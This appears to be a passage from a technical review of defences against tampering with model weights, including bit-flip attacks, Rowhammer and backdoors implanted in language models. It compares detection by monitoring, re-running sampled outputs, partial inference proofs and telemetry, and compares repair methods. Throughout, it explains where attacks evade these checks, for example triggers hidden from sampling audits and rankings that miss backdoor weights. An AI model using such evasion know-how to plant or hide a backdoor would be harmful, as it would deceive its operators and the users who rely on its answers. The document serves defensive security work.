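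Even a false-alarm rate of 3% would be a problem for a busy service, because the published procedure makes a decision for each input. With a million requests a day, the service would raise about 30,000 false alarms daily, and nearly all its alarms would be false because tampering is rare. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, since tampering normally persists. But a run of unusual inputs could have the same effect, a problem Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work.

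The accuracy and overhead figures also come from different versions of the detector. Rahaman and colleagues measured accuracy with three large classifiers running together in software on a graphics card, but they estimated overhead for a much smaller neural network built into a chip. They don't report how accurate the small version is. The loss was one of the most useful signals in their ranking, but computing it normally requires the correct answer, which a deployed model isn't given.

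On these estimates, the full monitor adds about 10% to the running time and less than 3% to the energy use. Using only about 20 counters reduces the added time to 6.3%, with an accuracy of 93.6%. Checksums such as HASHTAG's take less time and never raise a false alarm on untouched weights, so an operator who can read the weights should start with them. The best reason to add activation monitoring is that it might also detect faults in the computation, which a check of the weights would miss.

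### Running a sample of answers again

A customer with a trusted copy of the model can check the provider's answers by running the same requests again. But two runs of an unaltered language model often give different text. Computers round floating-point numbers, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different GPUs, and even different numbers of simultaneous users, can change the order.

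*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, set to choose the most likely token each time, produced 80 different answers when given the same prompt 1,000 times. Requiring outputs to match exactly would therefore wrongly flag many honest providers.

Their method reduces the differences by fixing the random choices. A language model gives each possible next token a score *s*, and the software adds random noise *n* multiplied by a setting called the temperature, *T*. It then chooses the token with the largest total:

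*s* + *T* × *n*.

If the provider and the customer start their random-number generators from the same seed, they use the same noise. Only small differences in the scores remain, and more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

When a token doesn't match, the customer calculates how far its total falls below that of the token the trusted copy would have chosen. Suppose the highest total is 5.2. If the provider's token has a total of 5.1, rounding could explain the gap of 0.1. If its total is 1.0, rounding is unlikely to explain the gap of 4.2. The customer caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

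This worked well for changes that affect the whole model. With 300 tokens of output, the method separated a model quantised to 4 bits from an honest one almost perfectly. Storing the cached results in 8 bits, a smaller change, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Allowing for several types of GPU made the smallest changes hard to detect in one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, because honest runs differed more from one another.

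A second version compares compressed activations, which differ slightly even when the chosen tokens match. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. But the provider has to calculate and send this extra data, and the comparison can't show that the model chose the text in the normal way.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't test backdoors. A backdoor made by changing one weight might have so little effect on ordinary text that rounding differences would hide it. The method could then detect the backdoor only by checking an answer to a request containing the trigger. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger and the customer checks 1,000 random requests a day, the sample will include a triggered request about once every 100 days. If the attacker uses the trigger only once, the chance of checking that request equals the share of requests the customer checks.

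Even then, averaging could hide a short false answer among thousands of normal tokens. The closest evidence is from a simulated fault that replaced 1% of tokens with random choices from the 32 most likely. The method detected it in Llama 3.1 8B, but the simple average did less well in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A customer looking for backdoors should therefore score answers individually as well as in batches, and shouldn't limit the largest gaps too tightly.

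Checking every answer would remove the risk that sampling misses an altered one. A model can process finished text three to five times as fast as it can generate it, so a full check would take roughly a fifth to a third of the original generation time, plus the time to reread the prompts. That could be worthwhile for a sensitive service, but the customer needs an intact copy of the weights, which rules out models whose weights are private.

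### Proofs that need no second copy

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a customer check a calculation without repeating it or having the weights. Producing the proof still takes an enormous amount of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates for one earlier system that imply about 41 days of work for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work of proof by having the provider prove only part of the calculation. Before the service starts, someone registers the correct weights. For each audit, the provider divides the calculation into chunks and publishes commitments, short values that fix the numbers passing from one chunk to the next. The audit then selects chunks at random, and the provider proves that the arithmetic in each selected chunk matches the registered weights. The provider must also prove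 the first and last chunks, which tie the calculation to the prompt and the answer.

The next table shows the costs for models limited to eight tokens of text.

| Model | Chunks proved | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 7 of 47 | 277 seconds | 1.8 MiB | 1.7 seconds |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 47 of 47 | 1,256 seconds | 26 MiB | 17.7 seconds |
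| Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 | 1,259 seconds | 4.3 MiB | 46.3 seconds |

These times exclude running the model, which took 13.5 hours for Llama-2-70B on a machine without a GPU. Registering that model took another 5.4 hours, but the provider has to do this only once for each version.

The savings come from leaving most of the arithmetic unchecked. In the Llama-2-70B test, three of the five proved chunks were chosen at random from 161. If one of the 161 is wrong, an audit has a 1.9% chance of including it. It takes 37 independent audits to reach a 50% chance and 160 to reach 95%. Lim and Yong's method can also cover twelve TinyLlama requests with one proof, at about 15 seconds per request, but all twelve then share a single random selection.

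A proof can expose a lasting change to the weights that running answers again can miss, because an altered weight usually makes the arithmetic in its chunk wrong on ordinary requests too, even if the final answer stays the same. Repeated audits could therefore find a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger. A change in the last layer, such as OneFlip's, should fail the first audit because the provider always has to prove that chunk. If an attacker restores the weight after one triggered request, only an audit of that request could reveal the change.

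The proof also applies to a version of the model that uses integers instead of floating-point numbers. For TinyLlama, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token only about 85% of the time, so a proof about one isn't evidence about the other. Lim and Yong used test parameters that would not be secure in a real service. They work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the protocol commercially. The results show that a partial proof is possible for a model of this size but still far too slow for routine use.

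### Finding the program that changed the weights

A failed hash check shows that the weights have changed, but not what changed them. Telemetry, a continuous record of what the machine is doing, could help the operator find the program responsible. Any write to the weights' memory after loading deserves an explanation, unless it is part of a planned update the operator has listed.

Standard security tools can't easily detect these writes. According to *GPU Runtime Security*, an article by the security vendor Edera, the operating system sees only a general request to run a job on the GPU, not which parts of the card's memory the job reads or writes. Counters in the main processor also record the GPU's work only indirectly.

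The company Stealthium sells monitoring software intended to fill this gap. In *Hands Off*, a post on the company's website, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a demonstration in which a malicious Python package uses ROME to change a small language model's answer by editing its weights in GPU memory. They claim that Stealthium's sensor can trace every program launched on the GPU to the Python code that launched it. They describe detecting the weight changes themselves, and identifying the code that made them, as ongoing research.

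The vendor makes these claims about its own product and tested them in its own laboratory. The company told SecurityWeek that its software searches telemetry for "hints of compromise", which suggests an analyst may still have to decide what an alert means. An operator considering such a product should ask how often it misses weight changes and how often it raises false alarms during normal updates.

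*ShadowScope* (2025), an academic paper on a related problem, proposes checking whether GPU programs run as expected by measuring side-channel signals, the indirect traces that a computation leaves in the hardware. It independently supports the idea of monitoring GPU execution, but it doesn't confirm Stealthium's claim to link weight changes to Python code.

Tracing writes would be most useful against a malicious package or a compromised serving program, because both change weights through ordinary GPU operations. It would work less well against Rowhammer, which changes weights without writing to them. After a page-table attack, the attacker's program writes to the weights using addresses that may appear to belong to its own memory, so the sensor would have to track physical memory locations to detect the tampering.

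## Using influence rankings to protect a model

A defender can run an attacker's search on their own model before deploying it, to rank the weights by how much damage a change to each could do. HASHTAG uses such a ranking to decide which layers to hash. Defenders can also use a ranking to choose which weights to repair automatically, where to place decoys, or which parts of the model to rearrange. Ranking is most useful on small devices that can't protect every weight equally.

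The defender can choose which bits to protect, as well as which weights. FlipGuard, the method in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (2025), protects exponent bits and fine-tunes the model to tolerate errors. At a 1% error rate, it reduced the accuracy loss of BERT, an older language model, by an average of 9.27%. FlipGuard was designed for hardware faults, and a model that tolerates those can still fail when an attacker flips a few chosen bits.

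### Repairing the most sensitive layers

*SANAI* ranks the layers of an image classifier by flipping 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measuring how far accuracy falls. It then protects the most sensitive layers with an error-correcting code. One version of the code covers the top four bits of each of 12 weights, 48 bits in all, and can repair up to 12 errors. An attack that flips only the highest bit of each weight can cause at most 12 errors per group, so the code can repair the damage however many groups the attack hits.

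Each group of 48 bits needs 88 check bits. The method hides them in the low bits of less sensitive weights, called carriers, so the model takes up no extra memory. A secret key determines how to read the check bits and which weights belong to the same group. The carriers can hold enough check bits to protect at most about 48% of an 8-bit model.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the most damaging 1% of weights were in layers that make up 24.8% of the model. With those layers protected, accuracy was 95.0% at a 6% bit error rate, compared with 15.0% without protection. This error rate is more than a hundred times the share of cells that Tol and colleagues found vulnerable in real memory.

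The result assumes that the carrier weights stay clean. The test put errors only in the protected layers, so it shows that the code can repair errors there, but not that the other 75% of the model is safe without protection. A harder test also put errors in the carriers. At an error rate of 12%, this lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 89.3%. Even 89.3% is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. If 12% of all bits are wrong, a group and its check bits contain about 16 errors on average, but the code can repair only 12.

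Protecting more weights can reduce accuracy. When *SANAI* extended its protection to 56.5% of the ResNet-18, accuracy at the 6% error rate fell to 79.1%, probably because some check bits no longer fitted in clean carriers.

Chosen flips are a better test of the ranking. With 10% of the model protected, the CIFAR-10 network kept 94.9% accuracy after 500 flips chosen by progressive bit search, compared with 10.1% without protection. The secret grouping was essential, because when neighbouring weights shared a group, the same flips overloaded 22 groups and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. On ImageNet, the method repaired every protected group in ResNet-18, but accuracy was only 1.5% because the attack had also damaged the unprotected 90% of the model.

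The paper also tested attackers who knew the defence. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, an attacker who knew how the weights were grouped needed about 600 errors to do as much damage as 26 flips did to the unprotected model. When the grouping was secret, the method fully restored the model at every number of errors tested, up to 1,300.

### Decoys

The locations that progressive bit search chooses depend on the attacker's sample of images. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, ran the search on a ResNet-20 three times, each with a different sample. The flips in each attack were concentrated in a few layers, but no layer had a flip in all three attacks. A defender who watches a fixed set of layers could therefore miss an attack that uses a different sample.

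NeuroPots instead adds weaknesses where the defender chooses. A weight's gradient depends on its incoming signal, so making one neuron's output four times as large makes the gradients of its outgoing weights about four times as large, as long as the rest of the network responds as before. The attacker's search is then likely to choose those weights. Dividing them by four would keep the network's output the same, but flipping the top bit of one would still change that weight by 128 steps, and the larger signal would make the effect on the next neuron's input four times as large.

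The defender can create these decoys by briefly retraining the model or by adjusting it directly. The defender then checks the decoy weights with a checksum or bit-by-bit comparison, and keeps a clean copy in protected memory. In ResNet-34, the decoys make up about 0.5% of the weights. Detection and repair take 0.69 milliseconds, compared with 14 milliseconds for running the network, and need 99 KB of storage for a 22 MB model.

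Liu and colleagues report that NeuroPots misses almost no attacks and restores accuracy to near its original level, their goal being to come within three percentage points. In a comparison of defences on ResNet-20, *ObfusBFA* reports that NeuroPots prevented 93.3% of the damage but lowered accuracy by one percentage point and increased running time by 9.7%.

These results depend on keeping the decoys' locations secret. The researchers considered three kinds of attacker: those who know nothing about the decoys, those who know how the method works but not where the decoys are, and those who know the exact locations. They did not attempt repair against the third kind, because those attackers can bypass the defence completely.

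*Crossfire* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, points out that NeuroPots can't detect changes to neurons other than its decoys and so can't confirm that it has restored the model. This seriously limits its use against backdoors. The decoys attract a search that follows the gradient of the ordinary loss, but OneFlip selects weights by bit pattern, so it should not favour them.

### Moving and spreading influential weights

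*ObfusBFA* moves the influential weights to new positions in memory without changing their values. It ranks weights by the size of their gradients, then inserts dummy neurons whose weights are all zero, or dummy layers that pass their input through unchanged. The model's outputs stay the same, but every weight after an insertion shifts position. The method then checks that no influential weight has moved to a position previously held by another influential weight. Bit flips aimed at the old positions should then do no more harm than random ones.

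Ten chosen bit flips reduced an unprotected ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.84% to 0.10%, while the protected version stayed at 75.85%. On CIFAR-10, protection reduced the success rate of *TBT*'s backdoor in ResNet-20 from 93.99% to 2.22%. The protected ResNet-20 took 6.6% longer to run.

The defence also worked fairly well against attackers who knew its method but not which random changes it had made. These attackers flipped many more bits, hoping to hit the right ones. *ObfusBFA* reports no significant drop in accuracy, but ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 each lost about nine points of accuracy in their worst test, which is enough for an operator to notice. The highest success rate among the targeted attacks was 22.9%.

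The method works only if random flips are harmless, which is largely true for 8-bit weights but not for floating-point ones. Inserting whole weights moves a flip to a different weight but leaves it at the same bit position, and flipping the top exponent bit of even a random floating-point weight often does serious damage. The attacker also mustn't learn the new layout. *ObfusBFA* suggests changing the layout regularly, for example every ten minutes, but Yao and colleagues' attacks took less than ten minutes after preparation. Moving the weights also doesn't detect flips, so those that hit unintended weights stay in the model.

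A defender can also make individual weights less influential. Suppose a signal of 2 passes through a weight of 0.6 and contributes 1.2 to the next neuron. If the defender replaces it with two signals of 1, each with its own weight of 0.6, the total contribution stays the same. Each weight then has half the original gradient, and flipping a bit in one does about half the damage.

*Forget and Rewire* (Nazari, Mohammadi Makrani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that rewires the linear layers of transformers to hide critical weights and redistribute their work. *FaRAccel* (Nazari, Saber Latibari and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as strongly resilient to bit-flip attacks but says that rewiring while the model runs adds non-negligible running time and memory use. It proposes a hardware accelerator to reduce both. As with the other methods, the benefit depends on identifying the right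 weights. Redistributing the work of weights that matter for ordinary accuracy may not protect the weights a backdoor would use.

### Restricting the weights or training for resilience

Some defences limit how much a flipped bit can change a weight, instead of guarding particular bits. In a binarised layer, each weight can take only two values, such as −0.1 and 0.1, so a flip changes it by 0.2. In an 8-bit layer whose largest weight is 1, flipping the top bit changes a weight by about 1. An attacker therefore needs many more flips to ruin a binarised model. *DeepNcode* (2024) cites a claim that RA-BNN, a fully binarised design, improves resistance to progressive bit search by a factor of more than 125.

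This advantage may not carry over to targeted attacks. *ObfusBFA* compares several defences using ResNet-32 and CIFAR-10. The second attack in the table, an earlier method by Bai and colleagues, makes the model mislabel one chosen image. The Aegis defence adds early exits to the network and chooses among them at random.

| Defence | Change in accuracy | Success rate of *TBT* | Success rate of Bai and colleagues' attack |
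|---|---|---|---|
| BIN, partly binarised weights | −2.26 points | 94.8% | 100% |
| RA-BNN, fully binarised | −1.71 points | 74.5% | 100% |
| Aegis | −1.26 points | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| *ObfusBFA* | +0.01 points | 8.11% | 1.9% |

The rows may not be fully comparable, because *TBT* succeeded only 76.78% of the time against the unprotected ResNet-32 in the same paper. Either BIN makes the attack easier or its figure comes from a different set-up. But both binarised designs clearly failed against the second attack. Piece-wise clustering also failed to stop Bai and colleagues' backdoor, though it made the attack require many more flips.

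In 2019, Rakin and colleagues tried training a model to withstand bit flips, but it did not help. A later method uses the Hessian to reduce the number of weights that cause serious damage when corrupted. According to *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025), models trained this way and protected by NeuroPots decoys took twice as many flips to lose 10% of accuracy as other models with the same number of decoys. They needed 60% to 80% fewer decoys for the same resistance.

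The 2019 result therefore doesn't rule out training as a defence, but doubling the number of flips an attack needs is a modest gain when that number is only a dozen. Doubling helps more on real memory, where each extra flip requires another suitable weak cell.

### When the defender ranks the wrong weights

A ranking is useful to the defender only if it agrees with the attacker's, and whether they agree depends on the loss and the data used to compute them. A ranking based on ordinary accuracy can put weights that suit a backdoor at the bottom, because only the trigger activates them.

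A defender who ranks bits by how much accuracy drops when they are flipped can overlook bits that matter for resisting adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. In *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021) attacked networks trained to resist such inputs. They searched for bits that would weaken this resistance when flipped while keeping the ordinary loss low. In a small network, flipping 30 of 493,648 bits reduced robustness by 59.9% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

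The choice of ranking also matters when the attacker only wants to ruin accuracy. In a test on Qwen2-0.5B, *SANAI* first ranked layers by the size of their weights. This left all ten attacked weights unprotected, and accuracy on MMLU stayed at 25.8%, about chance. Ranking by gradient times weight protected all ten and restored accuracy to 45.6%.

But the defender in this test calculated gradients from four sets of MMLU questions, and the attacker used the same kind of data. Real defenders can't count on such a close match. Even with a well-matched ranking, a defender can protect too little of the model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten flips in one layer reduced MMLU accuracy from 71.0% to 27.0%. Protecting the top 10% or 20% of the model made no difference because the attacked layer wasn't included. Protecting the top 30% covered that layer, and accuracy fully recovered.

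*SANAI* defended a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 against an attack that makes a classifier mistake one class for another. The attack's success rate fell from 95.3% to 4.5% because nearly all its bit flips landed in the final layer, which was protected. That attack needs no trigger, so its gradients come from ordinary images. Backdoors give the attacker more choice of which weights to change. Costales and colleagues implanted one using randomly selected blocks of weights, which no ranking could have predicted, and it worked 82% of the time.

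A defender can reduce the mismatch by combining rankings based on several losses, including ones that treat each class as the attacker's target. The defender can also protect a small final layer in full. Neither step accounts for a trigger the defender has never seen.

Using the ranking to decide how often to check each weight is safer than using it to decide which weights to ignore. Suppose a program can check 2% of the model on each pass. A simple rotation covers everything in 50 passes. If the program instead checks the top-ranked 1% every time and rotates through the rest, it finds a change in the top group on the next pass but takes 99 passes to cover everything else. A backdoor outside the top group could go undetected for about twice as long, but the program would still find it.

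### Repair after an alarm

A defender who finds altered weights can delete them, correct them or replace them with clean copies. The table compares these options, using results from different models and attacks.

| Repair | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Set the group to zero (RADAR) | ResNet-18 on ImageNet recovers from 0.18% to at most 66.33% | deletes intact weights too |
| Correct the errors from check bits (*SANAI*) | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 recovers from 10.1% to 94.9% | fails if a group contains too many errors |
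| Restore the decoys from a backup (NeuroPots) | 0.69 ms and 99 KB for ResNet-34, including detection | leaves changes elsewhere in place |
| Reload the whole model | up to about five seconds for 16 billion weights | interrupts the service |

Zeroing needs no backup, which makes it useful for a device that has to keep running. But it doesn't restore the original model, and *Crossfire* notes that it adds damage when there are many bit flips, because each zeroed group also contains weights the attacker hadn't changed.

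An error-correcting code can restore the exact values of the bits it covers without a second copy of the model, but it can return wrong values without warning when a block has more errors than it can correct. This happened in 44% to 47% of such blocks when *SANAI* tested hardware that corrects errors as it reads the weights. The paper's main hardware design therefore only raises an alarm and leaves the repair to software.

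Reloading a trusted copy is the most reliable repair because it replaces every weight, including those whose changes the detector missed. *LM-Fix* reports that its repair method for language models is more than 100 times as fast as a full reload. The speedup matters much more on a small device with slow storage than on a server that can reload in a few seconds.

A Merkle tree is a good compromise if the operator has stored its intermediate hashes safely. Comparing them with new hashes shows which blocks have changed, so the operator can copy only those blocks from the trusted model and then hash everything again. If the final hash matches, the repair is complete.

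Before overwriting anything, the operator should save the altered weights, since they may be the only evidence of what the attacker did. The operator should also check the clean copy, because Rowhammer can corrupt the copy of a file that the operating system keeps in memory. After a Rowhammer attack, the operator should put the weights in different physical memory so the same weak cells can't corrupt them again. These repairs don't remove the attacker's access to the machine or correct the answers the model gave before the alarm.
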